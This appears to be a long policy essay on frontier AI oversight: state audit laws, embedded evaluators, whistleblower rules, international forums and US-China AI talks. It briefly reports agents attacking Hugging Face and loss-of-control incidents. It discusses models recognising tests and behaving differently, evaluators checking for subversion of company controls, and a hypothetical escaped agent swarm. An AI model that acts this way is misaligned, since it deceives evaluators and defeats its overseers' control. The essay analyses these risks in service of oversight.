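Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. But he objected to the June draft's three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid the freeze and let states respond to new dangers. It would also preserve much of the variation among state laws that industry complains about, and someone would have to decide whether a state's law was more protective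 than the federal one. The answer would not be obvious if the state required faster incident reports but fewer audits.

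## Outside auditors, evaluators and whistleblowers

A fine deters a developer only if somebody finds out about the breach, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Auditors examine that evidence to see whether the company has followed a standard, and evaluators test what its models can do and how they behave. Whistleblowers are employees who report what they have seen at work.

### What an outside check adds

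The most obvious benefit of auditors is that they make breaches more likely to be detected and punished, so smaller fines are enough to deter them.

An auditor can also reassure rivals. In the stag hunt described earlier, developer A holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B is holding back too. Suppose A thinks the odds are even, and an auditor who never raises false alarms then reports that B has kept to the limit. How much this reassures A depends on the share of breaches that the auditor would have caught:

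| Breaches the auditor catches | A's confidence in B after a clean report | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | race |
| 50% | 67% | either |
| 80% | 83% | hold back |

A developer that really is holding back therefore has a reason to hire a strict auditor, because a lenient one won't convince its rivals.

Auditors can also settle what a rule means. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's over Deep Think were both about the wording of the company's own commitment, and each company decided for itself what that wording meant. An auditor could have decided this before the release, though the decision would have mattered only if the company had to accept it or explain publicly why it didn't.

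### One audit from start to finish

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which Anthropic and OpenAI supported, on 6 July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template, after California's and New York's, and the audit as its most notable addition. From 1 January 2028, developers above the size thresholds in California's SB 53 must hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out most of the steps.

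The auditor judges the developer largely against the developer's own framework, which must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and with the Act's publication duties.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, but the state does not license auditors.

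The auditor then gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company can make the auditor work on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or explicitly require the auditor to test any models. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for frontier AI. If a company has promised in its framework to hold back any model that gives expert help with biological weapons, one auditor might only check that the company has a test report on file. A more thorough auditor would repeat some of the tests and try harder than the company did to get dangerous answers.

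The report describes any material departures from the rules and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself but must explain them.

Only the attorney general can act on the report in court. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act gives no one the power to block a release over an auditor's findings. Because the audit is yearly, a model may have been on sale for months before the auditor examines it.

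According to a column in The Korea Times (2026), the law depends on a profession that doesn't yet exist to carry out these audits. California has begun to create one. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, a state agency must set criteria by January 2028 for which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one. If a developer does and is sued for harm, it can mention the audit in court, but the audit won't settle the case. An earlier version of the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, would have had a state commission publish minimum and advanced standards for AI systems. Under the final law, auditors propose their own methods when they apply.

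A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of auditors. From 2029 only registered auditors may carry out audits that state law requires, and the state can remove those who break the rules. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises it, forbids them to seek or accept one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply for a well-paid job at a frontier developer the day after finishing its audit report. The register will open a year after the first Illinois audits fall due, though Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), predicts that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit".

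### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can learn that by testing the model. Finally, models may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

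In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that in negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over publishing the results because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

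Ten days later Anthropic announced terms with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

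On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this is less than METR had proposed.

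The access also falls short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

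Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems right. The most valuable term may be Apollo's right to say publicly which questions it couldn't assess and how redactions or a refused confirmation limited its conclusions. Readers can then give the report less weight where OpenAI withheld evidence, which gives OpenAI a reason to provide it.

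Some of the evaluators also have business ties to the companies they examine. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and says they should hold no shares in the company. Yet one of them, the consultancy Accenture, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, while the nonprofits in its planned pilots would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

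### Government testers and the power to stop a release

Government testers don't depend on developers for money, but they may depend on them for access to models. The US scheme under Executive Order 14409 gives agencies up to 30 days with certain models if the developer agrees. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also needs developers' agreement to test models before release and has no legal power to demand access. Its staff can study dangers that private evaluators may not have clearance to discuss, such as the details of a weapon. But a developer that dislikes the findings could delay or refuse access to its next model.

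| | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | What becomes public | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | developer | developer | summary and redacted report | none |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | usually the developer | developer | details of auditors and their methods | none |
| **US testing scheme** | government | government, if the developer takes part | nothing the developer must publish | none under the order |
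| **UK AI Security Institute** | government | government, if the developer takes part | nothing the developer must publish | none |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits in its pilots pay their own way | developer | evaluators' reports, with redactions | none |

Outside auditors, evaluators and whistleblowers can't stop a release themselves, so someone else has to act on what they find. The company can do so voluntarily, and the external auditor in the White House Accord also relies on the company's board to act. The European Commission can restrict a model under the AI Act. The US Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, so a developer in the American scheme can't assume the government will only give advice.

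### Private regulators in competition

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, proposed giving private checkers much more power. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they start from the problem that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. Their scheme has four parts:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
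2. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve this outcome.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of one of them and follow its rules, but can choose which one and switch later.
4. The government checks the private regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

Private regulators would compete to find the cheapest method that works. One might require outside testers before each release, while another might build software that monitors a client's models continuously. If the monitoring prevented as many accidents for less money, companies would move to it without waiting for a legislature to act.

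One objection is that developers may save the most money by choosing the regulator that requires the least of them. Suppose one regulator requires eight weeks of testing and another requires two, and each week of delay costs a developer $50 million. Choosing the lenient regulator saves $300 million, far more than any likely difference in fees. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring outcomes. That could work for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for officials to compare one regulator's clients with another's, but it would work badly for catastrophes. If one regulator's clients have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster and another's have a 0.1% chance, their chances of going five years without one are about 95% and 99.5%, so both will probably have a perfect record. The government would have to judge the regulators on indirect evidence, such as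 near misses and spot checks of their tests, and would need much of the expertise it originally lacked.

Companies have long chosen and paid their own financial auditors. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors of listed companies and punish bad work. Congress also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made an independent committee of each company's board responsible for hiring the auditor.

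But companies still choose their auditors. In 2023 the public board's inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, but the finding shows why auditors themselves need inspection. Financial auditors also have advantages that AI auditors lack. They work to detailed common standards, and investors who may lose money want the accounts to be accurate.

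*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a more radical change. Factories there had chosen and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For the experiment, the state assigned auditors at random to one group of factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the reforms were introduced together, the result can't show how much of the improvement came from ending the factories' choice of auditor. Pollution is also far easier to measure than the danger of an AI model.

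Still, the experiment suggests that the rules in Illinois are too weak. They forbid a developer to tie the auditor's fee to the result, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor the next year. If the state assigned the auditor and paid it from a levy on developers, the auditor would no longer risk losing a client by being strict. This risk may matter less for now, because there are so few qualified evaluators that a developer who wants a credible report can't easily replace METR. It will matter more once large consultancies enter the market.

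### What employees can report

The public may hear about only a fraction of AI incidents. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Auditors mostly examine what the standard covers and the records the company has kept. Employees are there all year and know about other things, such as a manager's order to rerun a test until the model passes, or an incident that nobody wrote down. But they usually see only part of the company, may misjudge what they see, and often own shares that would lose value if they spoke up. A tip may therefore be most useful when auditors use it to decide where to look.

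The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its whistleblower rules in the state's Labor Code. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Illinois forbids a developer to silence or punish employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they reasonably believe that the developer is breaking the law or creating a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on any investigation. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them personally.

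The Illinois Act protects reports to state and federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Neither group includes outside evaluators. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 suggests that this gap could matter. The company dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and disputed Balesni's account, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If they are, the evaluators now at OpenAI will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

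### What a clean report can prove

An audit proves little if the standard is vague. If a framework says only that the company will "consider appropriate safeguards" before a release, the company can pass by producing minutes of a meeting where it discussed them. A clean report could do harm if customers take it as proof that the models are safe.

Auditors can avoid part of this problem by checking claims about the models themselves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. For example, the claim "Our models have not tried to subvert our controls during internal use" is false if they have tried, even if the company's paperwork is good. But someone still has to make sure that developers don't claim only what is easy to show.

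Readers also need to know how thorough the audit was. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, works on standards for this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, describes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that was common at the time. The highest would be strong enough to rule out deception by the company, and an agreement between states might require that level.

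Even a thorough auditor may miss dangerous behaviour in a capable model. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while customers who run a million tasks a day would encounter it about 100 times daily. If the model also recognises nine in ten of the evaluator's tasks as tests and behaves safely in those, the evaluator's chance falls to about 1%.

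More access helps outside investigators, but it also gives them more evidence than they can read. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, quoted by Mother Jones, they wrote that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, added that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

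At OpenAI, Apollo will also check whether it could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion, for example in the notes a model writes while it works. If a model could plan an attempt without leaving a trace, Apollo's failure to find an attempt would be weak evidence that none had happened.

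## Forums and pledges among governments, companies and civil society

No authority can give orders to the United States or China the way Illinois can order a developer to hire an auditor. A government that breaks an international agreement faces only the consequences that other members choose to impose, and they often impose none. Governments still keep most of their treaties most of the time, and scholars have argued for three decades about why. Their disagreement bears on whether the AI forums governments have set up since 2023 can restrain anyone.

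### Why states keep their word

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments usually mean to keep the treaties they sign. Governments help write the terms, which therefore tend to suit them, and officials have no time to reconsider every obligation. Chayes and Chayes attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or changes that take longer than expected. They argued that punishment fixes none of these problems and that sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. They preferred to manage compliance by having members report what they have done, a committee settle what unclear rules mean, and richer members help those that fall behind.

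In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accept that compliance with international agreements is high but doubt that it shows much, because governments choose what to sign. Governments that avoid rules they would be tempted to break will comply without any enforcement. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep an agreement is, meaning how far it makes members depart from what they would otherwise have done. The deeper the agreement, the more a member can gain by cheating, and the heavier the punishment has to be to deter it.

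Suppose two governments each agree to slow their AI developers by d months. Each government loses d² from its own slowdown, because each further month hurts more than the last, and gains 4d from its rival's. If both comply, each has a net gain of 4d − d². A government that cheats still gains 4d but avoids the loss of d², so even if cheating is always caught, the agreement can last only if the penalty is at least d².

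| Penalty for cheating | Longest slowdown that can last | Gain to each government |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | none | 0 |
| **0.25** | half a month | 1.75 |
| **1** | one month | 3 |
| **4** | two months | 4 |

If the governments never agree to more than the penalty can support, they comply fully in every row. A researcher who counted only breaches would conclude that penalties make no difference, although they determine how much the agreement achieves. Doubling the slowdown requires four times the penalty. The penalty could be a fine or a threat by each government to end its own slowdown.

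The managerial theory of Chayes and Chayes suits a stag hunt, where each side wants to comply but needs to know that the other will, while the enforcement theory of Downs and colleagues suits a prisoner's dilemma. Real cases can combine the two. In 1995, Russia told the other members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, that it could not stop making them by the 1996 deadline. Foreign donors helped pay to close the factories, and production ended in 2000. But the other members also demanded regular progress reports and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, so the case can support either theory.

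The theories make different predictions about a promise to warn other governments of serious AI incidents. The managerial theory predicts that warnings will fail to arrive mainly because governments disagree about what counts as an incident, or because a developer has not noticed what its agents did. In that case, a clear definition and joint exercises should help. The enforcement theory predicts that a government will know about the incident and keep quiet, because a warning would reveal a weakness or a secret project. A clearer definition would make that breach easier to condemn but would not reduce the government's incentive to keep quiet.

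The predictions also differ for a limit on AI training. Chayes and Chayes would expect trouble from governments that cannot supervise their own developers. Downs and colleagues would expect the leading states to refuse the limit, or to set it above anything they planned to build. Breaches would support the managerial theory if they came mostly from poorly equipped governments with unclear duties, and count against it if capable governments were breaking clear, burdensome rules.

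### Who attends and who decides

In a multilateral forum, governments make the decisions, though they may let others listen or speak. In a multi-stakeholder forum, companies, campaigners, academics and engineers help write the rules, as they do for many of the internet's technical standards. Nearly all the main AI forums are multilateral but let non-government groups take part. The UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva included companies and civil society alongside all 193 member states, but the General Assembly, where only states vote, created it and decides whether it will continue. Companies, civil society and academics took part as observers in the Council of Europe's treaty talks, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024).

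Governments invite companies and civil society groups partly because these groups know things that officials don't. Chatham House, a London research institute, writes that regulators mostly rely on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily. It says the major labs each spend more in a week than the £100 million that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute in 2023 for two years. People and governments may also accept a rule more readily if they had a say in it. At a closed discussion in July 2026 that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of poorer countries to shape how the world governs AI.

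The companies a forum is supposed to restrain can come to steer it, a problem known as capture. In June 2026 France invited the heads of AI companies to a working lunch with G7 leaders at Évian, where regulation was among the subjects. In July Rwanda's president, the head of Salesforce and the head of the UN's telecommunications agency launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission's priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That is a worthy cause, but it also enlarges the market for the companies' products and sets no limit on what they build.

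Attending a forum doesn't prove influence, and companies lobby governments whether or not a forum admits them. Chatham House reports that by 2025 the digital industry was spending $175 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. Excluding outsiders might also have left less about safety on the Geneva agenda, since the governments that will make the decisions were less inclined than most of the guests to put restraining dangerous AI first.

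Wide participation among states creates a different problem, because the UN prefers to work by consensus. Chatham House warns that this can reduce a text to what the least willing member accepts. If each government were 99% likely to accept some duty, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept it would be about 93% for the seven members of the G7 but only about 14% for the 193 members of the UN. Drafters usually improve the odds by weakening the duty.

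When a forum decides by majority vote, no single state can veto a decision, but outvoted states can ignore it. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to two, over American objections, to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI. The panel could go ahead because it places no duty on the United States.

### What the forums require

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has counted more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, according to *global ai regulation at a time of transformation* (2026) by GPPi, a Berlin research institute. Most of these policies are not binding. The table lists the main international arrangements. Its last row follows a review of the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, who mentions no reporting duty and no penalty for a breach.

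| | Members | Main duties | Reporting | If a member breaks its word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI summits since 2023** | vary by summit | none that bind | none required | nothing |
| **G7 Hiroshima process** | seven states and the EU; companies volunteer | voluntary code of conduct for developers | companies answer a public questionnaire | nothing |
| **Council of Europe convention** | 21 signatories in June 2026 | protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used | each party reports to the others | talks between the parties |
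| **UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel** | all 193 UN members; 40 experts | none | the panel reports every year | nothing |
| **Network of AI safety institutes** | nine founding states and the EU | none that bind | members share methods and test results | nothing |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | 37 states by early August 2026 | yearly dues; cooperation on skills and standards | none mentioned | no penalty mentioned |

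These arrangements do not fairly test either theory of compliance, because most of them contain no duty precise enough to break. The lack of precise duties itself supports the prediction by Downs and colleagues that governments without a means of enforcement will settle for shallow rules. But the arrangements are at most a few years old, and their members may have wanted something other than restraint from them.

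The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU declared there that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and agreed to keep meeting. The Seoul summit of 2024 is best known for the developers' promise to write safety frameworks. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity and contained too little about national security. More than 80 countries and organisations, this time including the United States, endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi in February 2026.

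Neither theory easily explains the refusals in Paris, since the two governments would have had to give up almost nothing to comply with the statement. They refused because of how signing would reflect on their politics. Signing such a text is therefore poor evidence that a government accepts a limit, and refusing is not much better evidence that it would reject one. The summits probably did more good through their by-products. Bletchley led to an international scientific report on AI safety, and Seoul led to the network of safety institutes.

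The Hiroshima process comes closest to what Chayes and Chayes recommend. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers, such as testing models and reporting incidents. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations had answered by that April, though there was no penalty for not doing so. Nobody checks the answers, and a company can stop answering. Companies also describe their procedures in their own words, which provides too little information to reassure a rival or help a regulator find breaches. A year after the reporting began, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which did not violate the code. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from Évian a month later did not refer to the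 process.

### A binding treaty with wide exits

The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, began negotiating a treaty on AI in 2022. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024 and legally binds the states that ratify it. These states must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people ways to complain.

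The convention's duties are firmest for public authorities. For private companies, each government can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks through other suitable measures. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. GPPi concludes that these exemptions will probably weaken the convention's effect, and notes that China took no part. It adds that the compromises made the convention more robust in another sense, because more countries can join and the parties can adapt it to new technology.

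The exemptions closely match the enforcement theory. Governments accepted binding law where it required little of them and avoided it where it affected their companies and armed forces. A managerial theorist could answer that a treaty with loose terms can tighten later, as the ozone treaties did. A 1985 framework convention asked governments mainly to cooperate on research, and within two years most of them had agreed to exact limits on ozone-depleting chemicals in the Montreal Protocol. Unlike the leading AI powers, however, the states that made most of those chemicals were ready to accept limits.

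Even participation has come slowly. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which Magliveras overlooks when he writes in August that nobody has ratified it. Albania signed a month later, bringing the number of signatories to 21 by the Council's count. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council members. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government database, lists the EU's ratification and Albania's signature but gives no date of entry into force for the EU. Ratification also changes little within the EU, because the EU intends to meet its obligations through the AI Act, which it had already passed.

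### Experts, testers and a rival organisation

The UN's two AI bodies are meant to inform governments. The scientific panel, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. It argued that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The chairs declined to recommend any policy because they thought doing so would politicise the panel. That restraint probably makes it easier for Washington and Beijing to accept the same estimate of a danger. Accepting it would remove one reason for them to refuse a limit, but they could still be tempted to cheat on it.

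The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Global Dialogue is to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, unless the General Assembly extends it. The adviser whom the United States sent to Geneva spoke mainly about adoption and growth. Magliveras argues that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding rules, and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

The network of safety institutes does more practical work. Its founders, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, have tested the same models together to find out why their results differ. In December 2025, it renamed itself a network for "measurement, evaluation and science". A limit on dangerous capabilities would need agreed testing methods, since two governments can't comply with the same threshold if they measure it differently. China is not a member, and in July 2026 a Chinese state research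 academy launched its own initiative to pool the world's testing resources. If the two groups develop separate methods, the vagueness that Chayes and Chayes blame for breaches will get worse.

China has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement for it on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). Eight more states soon joined them, including five that signed on 31 July, Iran and Vietnam among them (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). The 37 signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States or any EU country (SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026)).

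The organisation has a Secretariat and a Council on which every member sits. It will train people, match countries that need AI services with suppliers, and coordinate rules and technical standards. Its work is limited to civilian uses. One of its purposes is to address AI's risks, and Magliveras thinks the Council could adopt binding principles without a new treaty.

The Council is to decide by consensus if it can. Otherwise a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two thirds of all members must attend. If the 29 original signatories were the members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 could carry a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras says 13, which is just short of two thirds.) The agreement takes effect once three states ratify it, so the organisation could start with very few members. A member can leave after a year's notice. The Council may also accept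 money from companies if it judges that this does not distort the organisation's purposes.

Most of the organisation's members are attracted mainly by help with skills and equipment. The managerial theory supports giving this help, because a government with no AI engineers cannot supervise a developer, however sincere its promise. But China is the only member with the frontier developers that a limit would need to restrain, and joining did not commit it to any limit. SESEC also leaves open whether the organisation will let its members develop rules together or lead them to adopt Chinese standards.

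Chatham House attributes the lack of deeper cooperation to the interests of the two leading powers, the United States and China. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it sees no reason to let an international agreement do it. China cannot accept inspectors who would see its developers' model weights and training methods. Chatham House suspects that only a crisis will make governments build a serious system. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that an alarming incident does not always make them do so.

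### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. They issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* presents this agreement as a product of the Geneva talks. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

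When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the US and China agreed to restart government talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May but gave no agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador in Washington had spoken more broadly of checking the brakes before setting off.

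Several Chinese scholars favored modest steps. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. She warned that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggested extending the understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insisted on reciprocity and said China would not accept risk assessment rules written by the United States alone.

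Trump and Xi met again in Washington on 24 and 25 September. The White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November", and a separate channel for AI incidents (fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Beijing did not immediately comment (CNA, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). The Chinese foreign ministry later described the dialogue in similar terms but used its own name for it. Trump had played down expectations before the meeting, writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

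The White House gave no date for opening the US-China channel for AI incidents, and did not define an incident or list the information each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche fears that without shared criteria one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

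The managerial theory describes this problem well, at least in part. If a swarm of agents escapes from an American laboratory and attacks Chinese hospitals, Washington has a strong reason to tell Beijing quickly that nobody ordered the attack, even without a penalty for silence, because silence could lead to retaliation. The incentive to disclose an accident is much weaker when it happens inside a secret military project and has not yet harmed anyone abroad.

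The leaders' third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. In the Xinhua quotation carried by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for human control of AI but did not mention military decisions. During the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

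Trump and Xi should hold a fourth meeting at the G20 summit, at a resort that Trump's family owns. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) gives the dates as 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) reports that by July the American hosts had cut back the summit's agenda and were treating it as a backdrop for that meeting. In early December 2026, before the summit, the two countries had the following arrangements.

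| | Basis | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Human control of nuclear decisions** | both governments' accounts of the 2024 meeting | a way to check |
| **Dialogue on AI** | confirmed by both governments | a published agenda or result |
| **Channel for incidents** | White House fact sheet | opening date, definition of an incident, procedure |
| **Exchange of testing methods** | Bessent's expectation | Chinese confirmation |
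| **Humans in major military decisions** | Bessent's account | a written text and a way to check |

The understanding on military decisions is the least clear. Bessent spoke of major operations in one sentence and of "any military decisions" in another. Under the narrower wording, a general could approve a campaign and then let machines choose every target. The wider wording would require a person to approve each strike, but an officer who approves 600 targets in an hour has six seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless the limits are clear. The two governments could write clearer limits, but neither can verify from outside whether the other's officers make these decisions themselves or only approve what a machine recommends.

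## Checking whether states keep an agreement

Foreign inspectors can observe little that would show whether a state is keeping a promise to have officers make military decisions. Training a frontier model is easier to detect, because it takes thousands of specialised chips, large cooling plants and as much electricity as a town uses. But chips and power lines show only that computing is taking place. Other states need to know much more to tell whether a state is keeping to a limit on AI.

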